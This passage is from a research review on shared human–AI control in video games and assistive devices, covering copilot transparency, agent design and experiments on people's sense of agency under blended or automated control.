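| Overly simple rule | The rule is too crude to explain what happens | "The button makes the character do something" |
| No rule | The player has no explanation for an event | Not knowing that the character can throw bombs |

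(The examples paraphrase the players' beliefs.)

Coincidences can reinforce these errors. One woman guessed that the B key would bring out the bomb, pressed it, and saw a bomb that the software had chosen anyway. If the software picks the bomb half the time, a useless key will seem to work half the time, and two presses in a row will both seem to work a quarter of the time. To find out whether the key does anything, the player also has to see what happens without pressing it. The players who understood the games best sometimes pressed keys and sometimes only watched.

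Wanting control made players more likely to misunderstand what their button did. One player who wished she could steer her Spelunky character tried to do so by pressing the left or right side of the spacebar. Eight of the ten players believed at some point that their button made the character jump or pick things up, and some pressed it in time with jumps that the software was making. Others became frustrated. One woman felt so uninvolved that she pressed the button constantly and often didn't notice when she lost.

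A shared jump button in Rocket League would be even harder to test in this way. The pilot's button works, so each time the pilot presses it on the ground, the car jumps and the pilot seems to be the one controlling it. The pilot can detect the copilot's input only when the car jumps without the pilot having pressed anything.

The findings don't settle whether two actors should control the same action. In both games in *Automation Confusion*, the player and the software controlled different actions, so the confusion arose under divided control. Mascetti and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as evidence against sharing an action. Cimolino and colleagues suggest more overlap, with the player able to command every action and the software stepping in only when the player does nothing, but they didn't test this. For a button, their proposal amounts to disjunctive triggering, the rule under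 which the GamePals player claimed the software's jump as their own.

The study also can't show how much of the confusion came from the automation, because the players never learned the games without it. All but one said they would rather have played without it. When one of them tried Spelunky with full manual controls, she couldn't get past the first platforms.

### Showing the copilot's inputs

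The most direct remedy for false causation is to show the pilot what the copilot is pressing. To analyse the GamePals matches, Mascetti and colleagues made videos with a picture of each person's controller, whose buttons lit up when pressed. The pilots had no such display during play. A small light for each of the copilot's actions would have shown the man with the jumping car what was happening, and the player who took credit for the software's jump might have seen that the software had pressed first.

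Showing an input doesn't explain it, however. A light that shows the copilot jumping would not have helped the player whose car turned round in the air. Cimolino built cues that also show what an action is for. In a version of Space Invaders, a red box marks the enemy the copilot has chosen to shoot, and a red line under the player's ship shows that the copilot is dodging a laser.

Similar displays exist for systems that blend commands. The interface in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) highlights the system's inferred goal and shows how much assistance it is giving at each moment. Such a display would suit averaged steering, where a pilot can't tell a weak response to their own input from a push by the agent.

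Players can misread even simple cues. In Ninja Showdown, five of the ten players thought at some point that the cue for the software's next weapon predicted the opponent's, and some chose their move because of it. Cimolino and colleagues had already explained the cues in a tutorial, so instructions alone were not enough. They suggest having the fighter say aloud what she plans to do.

Asking players whether they understand a display is a weak test of the display. Counting how often they have to correct the agent is more informative. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) includes this measure in its comparison of visual and auditory feedback from a robot.

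### Announcing what comes next

A warning before the copilot acts would help with unexpected actions. One GamePals player suggested on-screen arrows that would appear just before the copilot stepped in.

Warning the pilot of upcoming inputs is harder than displaying current ones, because Nexto doesn't produce a plan. At each decision it outputs only the commands for the next eighth of a second. To warn the pilot half a second before a jump, the system would have to either delay the jump by four decisions, by which time the ball may have moved, or predict what Nexto will do. Delaying works better for slower choices, such as going to refuel.

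The copilot can also signal its intention by how it moves. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has inferred that its user wants a tissue. The most efficient path also leads towards a cup, so the user can't tell which object the robot is reaching for. The robot therefore takes a path that clearly leads to the tissue. In Rocket League, a copilot that controls the steering could turn decisively towards a charging pad before the fuel runs low. This needs no extra display, but the detour takes extra time, and averaging the copilot's steering with the player's would hide half of the signal.

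### Talking to the copilot

The human copilot could tell the pilot what he had done and why, as he did after using the handbrake in one match. Mascetti and colleagues sorted the conversations into six topics: instructions, warnings, plans, commands, encouragement and small talk. Players wanted the software to handle the first four, but didn't ask it for encouragement or small talk. During the match with the software, several players talked to the supervising researcher instead, for example to ask which goal to aim at.

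One player especially valued commands and liked telling the human copilot when to boost. He said that with the software, he could only hope it would act at the right moment. However, small talk sometimes distracted players or made their inputs less precise.

Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026), in *What Can I Do for You*, tested a talking software companion in a virtual reality puzzle where 24 people pushed coloured stones onto matching circles to open a door. The companion was a separate character, so the game had no inputs to merge. Each person tried the game in four ways: playing alone, giving the companion spoken commands, agreeing a plan with it and carrying the plan out together, and watching it do everything.

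| Mode | Workload (0 to 20) | Experience score | Players who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing alone | 7.23 | 5.47 | 3 |
| Giving commands | 5.59 | 6.16 | 10 |
| Discussing a plan | 5.06 | 5.89 | 11 |
| Watching the companion | 3.69 | 2.61 | 0 |

Giving commands and discussing a plan both reduced workload compared with playing alone, and the two did not differ significantly. The very low score for watching is weak evidence about shared control, because the player had nothing to do. Coordination could also fail when the player and companion had separate bodies. One player complained that the companion had pushed a stone into their way.

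In an earlier trial with ten people, the companion carried out 46 of 48 spoken commands correctly on the first attempt. It responded to commands in one to three seconds and took three to five seconds in a discussion. These delays are acceptable in a puzzle, but Nexto makes 24 decisions in three seconds, so a spoken "jump" would come far too late in Rocket League. An instruction such as "save the fuel" would still be useful. Faster language models will shorten the delay, but the player also needs time to speak.

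Speech works best alongside a controller, with the player setting the goal in words and correcting the details by hand. *Assistron* (2026) combines the two for a robot arm. In a demonstration, the robot worked on its own for more than half the time, and the user stepped in at difficult moments, for example to position a pen above a cup.

### Matching the agent to the player

A copilot that plays more like its pilot might need less explanation. Mascetti and colleagues recommend letting players choose between agents with different styles, or training one agent that adapts. Players also differ in how much help they want. In a brain-controlled game described in *What Holds Back Brain-Computer Interfaces?* (2026), most of the ten players with cerebral palsy preferred 15% help, and full control with no help was the least common preference.

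Adding random mistakes to make Nexto weaker also makes it less predictable, and so harder to follow. Removing the tactics that confuse beginners would work better. For example, the filter that restricts Nexto to its assigned actions could also block its jumps when the ball is far away, without any new training. This should be optional, because it would disappoint the players who liked the software because it was so good.

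A more thorough solution is to train the agent with simulated partners that have human limitations. Simmons and colleagues do this in their divided version of Lunar Lander, where the agent fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters. Each of the 45 partners has its own delays, based on research into human reactions. On average, a partner takes 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees and another 60 to 80 to press a key, then must pause before acting again. The partners also miss small changes in speed and tilt. Unlike Nexto, the agent receives its partner's latest action as an input.

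The simulated partners behaved more like people than ordinary agents did. Twenty people playing alone pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second on average, compared with 1.62 for the simulated partners and 6.12 for ordinary agents. The benefit for teamwork is less clear. Across all types of simulated partner, agents trained with them averaged 250.8 points, about the same as agents trained by two established methods, which averaged 251.7 and 244.4. With slow, human-like partners, they beat agents trained by one of those methods by about 21 points, but their lead of about 10 over the other was not significant. They had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained with partners of that type. Simmons and colleagues plan to test the agents with 100 people.

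Unlike these simulated partners, real ones also change as they play. *NestRL* (2026) trains agents for mutual adaptation and tests them with people in the cooking game Overcooked. Its agents came to divide roles, with one starting or probing while the other waited and followed. A Rocket League copilot that waited to see where the pilot was heading would act more slowly, but would be less likely to start a manoeuvre the pilot didn't expect.

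## How much control people feel they have

People can feel in control of a movement that an agent produced, like the Rocket League player who took credit for the software's jump. They can also feel little control over a movement they largely steered themselves. Researchers therefore can't infer how much control someone feels from the authority a merging rule gives them alone, and have to measure the feeling separately.

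### Ratings and judged intervals

The simplest way to measure people's sense of control is to have them rate it after each attempt, often on a scale from 1 to 7.

The other common measure uses people's sense of time. When people choose to press a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the gap between the two as shorter than it was, an effect psychologists call intentional binding. Suppose the real gap is 500 milliseconds, and people estimate 400 after pressing the key themselves but 520 after a machine moves their finger. Researchers would take the shorter estimate as a sign that people felt more agency when they pressed the key themselves.

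People rate their control afterwards, so success or beliefs about the machine can influence their ratings. The ratings also depend on the wording of the question. For example, a driver may agree that they caused a turn but not that the car moved as they wanted. Estimates of the time between an action and its outcome are less affected by later reasoning. However, they require a distinct action and a distinct outcome, so they work for button presses but not for continuous steering.

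The two measures can give different results. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, had people give a computer an instruction to carry out. The judged intervals indicated agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. People still judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. A pilot who tells a copilot to refuel might likewise accept responsibility for the detour without feeling that they made it.

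### Matching the command or reaching the goal

According to one account of this feeling, the comparator model, people predict the result of their own command and compare it with what happens. The larger the mismatch, the less control they feel. According to a rival account, people infer from success that they were in control, for example because the car reached the ball.

The two accounts make opposite predictions when the pilot and the agent share a goal and the agent steers better. Suppose the car should steer at 0.2 to reach the ball, but the pilot oversteers at 0.8 while the agent steers at 0.2.

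| Rule | Executed steering | Gap from the pilot's command | Gap from the right value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human priority | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Equal average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blend, agent weight 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Agent priority | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Felt control should fall from the top row to the bottom if people judge it by how closely the output matches their command, and rise if they judge it by whether they get the result they wanted. In a blend, giving the agent more weight widens the gap between command and output but narrows the gap between the intended and actual result.

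Both accounts favour human priority when the pilot's and agent's goals conflict. If the pilot wants the boost pad and the agent steers for the ball, any departure from the pilot's command also takes the car away from the pilot's goal.

Many psychologists now think people use both kinds of evidence and rely more on whichever is clearer at the time. If so, the results of a blend should matter most when the pilot can't easily trace the car's movements back to the stick.

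### Two people in one virtual body

*Virtual Co-Embodiment* (Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct test of how people's sense of control follows the actual weight of their input. Twelve pairs of men sat at a table wearing virtual reality headsets, and each pair shared one virtual body. Its right hand followed a weighted average of the positions and orientations of the two men's controllers. One partner's weight was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the other partner had the rest.

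On each trial, the shared hand had to touch one of four spheres. In one task, each partner privately chose a sphere. In another, a halo marked the same sphere for both. In the last, both also had to follow a marked path to it. Each man completed 135 trials of about three seconds and rated his control from 1 to 7 after every one. Fribourg and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings for each task, which gives these values:

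| Task | No control | Half control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of sphere | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Same sphere for both | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Same sphere and path | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.9 |

In all three tasks, the men's ratings of how much control they felt rose steadily with the weight given to their input. They also felt some control when they had none, particularly when both partners were reaching for the same sphere. One wrote that after an excellent trial, "I wondered if it was actually me who had moved the arm."

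This result fits the goal account, but the comparator model also explains it. Two people reaching for the same sphere make similar movements, so a man with no control still saw the virtual hand move much as his own did. The virtual hand strayed further from the men's own hands in the free-choice task, and across trials, larger distances went with lower ratings (correlation about -0.84).

People also differed in how closely their feeling of control followed their actual control. Men who believed that events in their lives depend mainly on their own actions gave ratings that changed more with the weight. The study had no software partner, and the weight changed from trial to trial, so participants had little time to get used to any one weight.

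### More help from a robot, less felt control

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, ran a similar test with software. Twenty-four people used a joystick to bring a robot arm to a small can. The system blended the direction of their command with the straight path to the can, giving the robot a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The joystick still set the speed, so even at a weight of 1 the arm moved only while the person was pushing the joystick.

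People rated four statements about their control, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". As the robot's input was given more weight, their agency ratings fell on all four statements and the arm took shorter paths. Across 120 attempts, higher agency ratings went with longer paths (a correlation of 0.52), the opposite of what the goal account predicts. But the robot's weight affected both the ratings and the paths, so the correlation doesn't show that efficient movement itself makes people feel less in control. In some attempts, people rated their agency above the middle of the scale even though the robot's weight was high and the arm took a nearly direct path.

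Follow-up tests suggested that a change in weight affected the ratings most in the middle of the range. Geometry may explain part of this. If the person pushes forward and the robot pulls sideways equally hard, weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 turn the movement 18, 45 and 72 degrees away from the person's command. The direction therefore changes by 27 degrees for each step in the middle and by 18 for each step at the ends. Collier and colleagues propose the angle between the person's command and the actual movement as a live estimate of lost agency. For a car's steering, which has only one axis, the difference between the pilot's command and the executed one could serve the same purpose.

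The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues that found a similar pattern in how people judged time intervals. A computer helped people move a mouse pointer onto a target. Their judgments still indicated a sense of agency when the help was mild, but showed a significant loss of it when the help was medium or strong.

People who feel less in control don't always want less help. Collier and colleagues also gave participants a dial for setting the robot's weight. In about 54% of 192 attempts, the average setting was at or near 0.5, where the dial started, while about 20% were near full autonomy and only 5% were at no help. In two-thirds of the attempts, participants didn't change the setting during the attempt, so the starting value probably mattered a great deal. The participants also didn't depend on such an arm. In an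 earlier three-week study that Collier and colleagues cite, people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied on average with manual control than with full autonomy, even though autonomy took significantly less effort.

### When a computer ignores mistakes

Help had the opposite effect in an experiment reported in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015). Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square by pressing the left and right keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. On half of the 60 trials, if the dot was already heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any press that would turn it away. This is a form of agent priority in which the agent can block commands but not add its own.

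| Delay | Presses ignored | Effect of help on time taken | Effect of help on felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Faster | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Faster | Higher |

At the two longer delays, people felt more in control when the computer discarded almost half of their commands. Only one of the 17 participants noticed that many presses had no effect while the dot was heading for the square. In a statistical model of the ratings, better performance accounted for the entire effect of the computer's help. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary performance independently of help, so the model can't prove that better performance was the cause.

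Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, came closer to isolating the effect of success. People steered a dot, which responded after a delay, around obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. Arriving while the target was white counted as success and while it was blue as failure, so the steering was almost identical either way. People still reported more control after a success. A shorter delay also raised their ratings of control, independently of the result.

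Differences between Wen's dot and Collier's robot arm could explain the conflicting results. The dot's delay made it hard to link a movement to a key press, so people had more reason to judge their control by the result. A missing turn was also easy to overlook, since a brief press turned the dot by only 10 degrees. The robot arm visibly moved in directions that people hadn't chosen, and the researchers had told them about the help and asked them to compare its strength.

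This suggests that a Rocket League pilot will find an agent that blocks bad commands less intrusive than one that adds its own commands, but neither experiment compared the two directly.

### Who makes the decision

Dividing a task can also reduce felt control, even if the person keeps the final button. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people without particular flying expertise to supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft blocked the route, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The autopilot took over these steps one by one:

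| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| 3 | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| 4 | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the engagement. People estimated this delay after every trial. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

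With each additional step the autopilot took over, ratings fell and the estimated gap grew. The two measures were strongly negatively correlated within each person, with an average of -0.84. At the shortest actual gap, however, automation did not significantly affect the estimates.

The fourth level is hard to compare with the others because people pressed nothing and timed the gap from a light and a sound. The first three levels all ended with the same button press, so the differences between them are more informative. They suggest that people's sense of control comes partly from choosing what to do, as well as from the press itself. In a game where the copilot aims and the player fires, the player may therefore feel less responsible for a hit, even though only the player can fire.

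### Help that follows the person's intention

A person can feel responsible for a movement that a machine started if the timing is right. The device that helps a hand catch a falling ruler uses this effect, which Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) measured in *Preemptive Action*. They attached electrodes to the forearms of 12 people and asked them to tap a target with their ring finger as soon as it appeared. An electrical pulse moved the finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. After each tap, people rated their agency from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

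When the pulse came at the same moment as the target, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, close to people's normal reaction time, the rating was 6.81, but the pulse no longer made them faster. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With g as the time gained in milliseconds, and the sign chosen so that agency falls as g rises, it is

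A = 1/(1 + e^(0.017(g - 77.6)))

This gives 0.79 for no gain, 0.49 for a gain of 80 milliseconds and 0.20 for a gain of 160 milliseconds. The researchers chose the 80-millisecond gain as the best compromise. For a typical person, this meant sending the pulse 160 milliseconds after the target appeared.

The researchers tested that timing on 12 new people. The pulse made them faster than they were on their own, and they felt more agency than when the pulse came immediately. They still felt less agency than when they moved the finger themselves and the electrodes only made the skin tingle. When they were told to relax and let the pulse move the finger, the average rating was just 1.1, although the pulse and its timing were the same, so the difference came from their own intention to tap.

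Kasahara and colleagues relied on ratings because people's estimates of the time between movement and outcome would have been ambiguous. People often pressed the screen again after the pulse had made them tap it, so nobody could tell which of the two movements they had linked to the outcome.

Everyone in this task always wanted to tap, but in *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people sometimes want to keep still. Twelve people had to press a sensor when a green light came on and leave it alone when a red one did. One system sent its pulse at a preset time whatever the colour. The other sent it only after detecting electrical activity in the person's own muscle, which begins before the finger moves.

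| | Preset pulse | Pulse triggered by the muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control, green light (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Felt control, red light | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Correct responses | 50.4% | 89.2% |
| Reaction time, green light | 232 ms | 242 ms |

The preset pulse, like disjunctive triggering, leaves the person with almost no veto. The muscle-triggered pulse allows a veto but adds about 10 milliseconds of delay. In a separate test that involved no decisions, it was still 23 milliseconds faster than the person alone.

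A game controller could apply the same principle by letting the agent complete a jump only after the pilot starts to press the button. That would help a pilot whose presses are slow or weak, but not one who notices the ball too late.

### Softer help and learning the system

Inui and Ryu (2025), in *SoftNash*, varied the merging rule itself and asked people how much control they felt. Twelve people held a pen-like device and followed a moving point in three dimensions for 60 seconds at a time, while the device pushed their hand towards the point. Engineers call such guiding forces virtual fixtures. A single number, τ, set how far the device deferred to the person. In simplified form, if the device alone would apply a force r and the person's command corresponds to a force h, it applies

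(r + τh)/(1 + τ)

At τ = 0 it ignores the person, and at τ = 2 the person's command makes up two-thirds of the force.

Each person tried six values of τ, along with a standard virtual fixture and no help. At a τ of about 2, tracking was about as accurate as with the standard fixture, but the device opposed people's movements much less, and they reported a lower workload and more agency. So a designer may be able to restore some of people's sense of control without losing accuracy, at least when the person and the device are following the same point. The experiment compared different strengths of one kind of help and did not compare averaging with priority.

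People can also regain control by learning how the agent behaves. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), Aronson and Short argue that the user always has the last word, so designers should treat assistance as part of the machine the user is learning to operate. Under equal averaging, a pilot who learns that the agent always pulls 0.2 to the right can aim further left and get the turn they expected. The comparator model predicts that the feeling of control should then recover, because the pilot's predictions now include the agent.

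This works only if the agent's help is predictable. When the weight given to the agent's input depends on its confidence, the same push of the stick has different effects at different moments. A pilot who can't see the confidence level is unlikely to learn the pattern.

Users learn what an agent can do partly by testing its limits. In *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019), people deliberately drove at the edge of safety to see whether the assistance would save them, but were much more cautious without it. The researchers hadn't explained how the assistance worked, which may have encouraged this testing. Learning this way is risky in a real car.

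Showing people what the agent intends is safer. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) reports that people left the controls alone for 58% of a movement when they could see the system's goal and planned path, compared with 33% when they saw neither. Showing only the goal made no significant difference. People who can see the plan seem more willing to knowingly give up control.

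### Feeling in control without having it

An illusion of control can be harmless, or even welcome. The people in Kasahara's experiment wanted to tap the screen, and the pulse made them do it a little sooner. A player with a muscle condition may enjoy a goal more if it feels like their own, and they aren't being deceived if they know about the help and chose it.

Hiding the automation's help from operators is harder to defend. Wen and colleagues suggest that automation would probably strengthen the sense of agency if it improved performance without the operator noticing. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* similarly recommends letting operators keep working the controls even if the output doesn't entirely reflect their commands. Either approach could keep operators engaged, but would also mislead them about what their commands do. They could then accept blame for the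 machine's errors as well as credit for its successes.

A false feeling of control could also stop a person from correcting the agent. If Wen's computer had mistaken which corner held the square, it would have blocked presses that turned the dot away from the wrong corner. A person who felt in control might have blamed their own timing and kept pressing when they needed to switch the help off. If people judge their control by results, the feeling will fade only after something has gone wrong. That may be soon enough in Rocket League, where a missed ball loses the player a few seconds, but too late for a driver whose car is heading for an obstacle. None of these experiments tested whether people who wrongly felt in control were slower to intervene.

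People can also disengage when they feel too little control. Three of Tanaka's 12 participants said they did so when the preset pulse kept pressing the sensor against their wishes, and one "just stopped paying attention". A driver who reacts that way would also be slow to correct the automation.

People's sense of control may depend on who helps them as well as how much help they get. In a survey of 21 people about household robots, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) found that involving a third party in programming or operating the robot reduced the sense of control more than letting the robot act autonomously. Respondents also cared more about keeping control when a task seemed riskier. Letting pilots set the merging rule might therefore preserve some sense of control even when the agent does most of the steering.

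Designers could check for false impressions by comparing what people believe with what the system recorded. For example, they could ask a pilot after a match to estimate how many of the jumps were their own. One GamePals player made 4 of 76 jumps while sharing control with the software. A rating of how much control he felt wouldn't show whether he would have guessed that number or claimed half the jumps.
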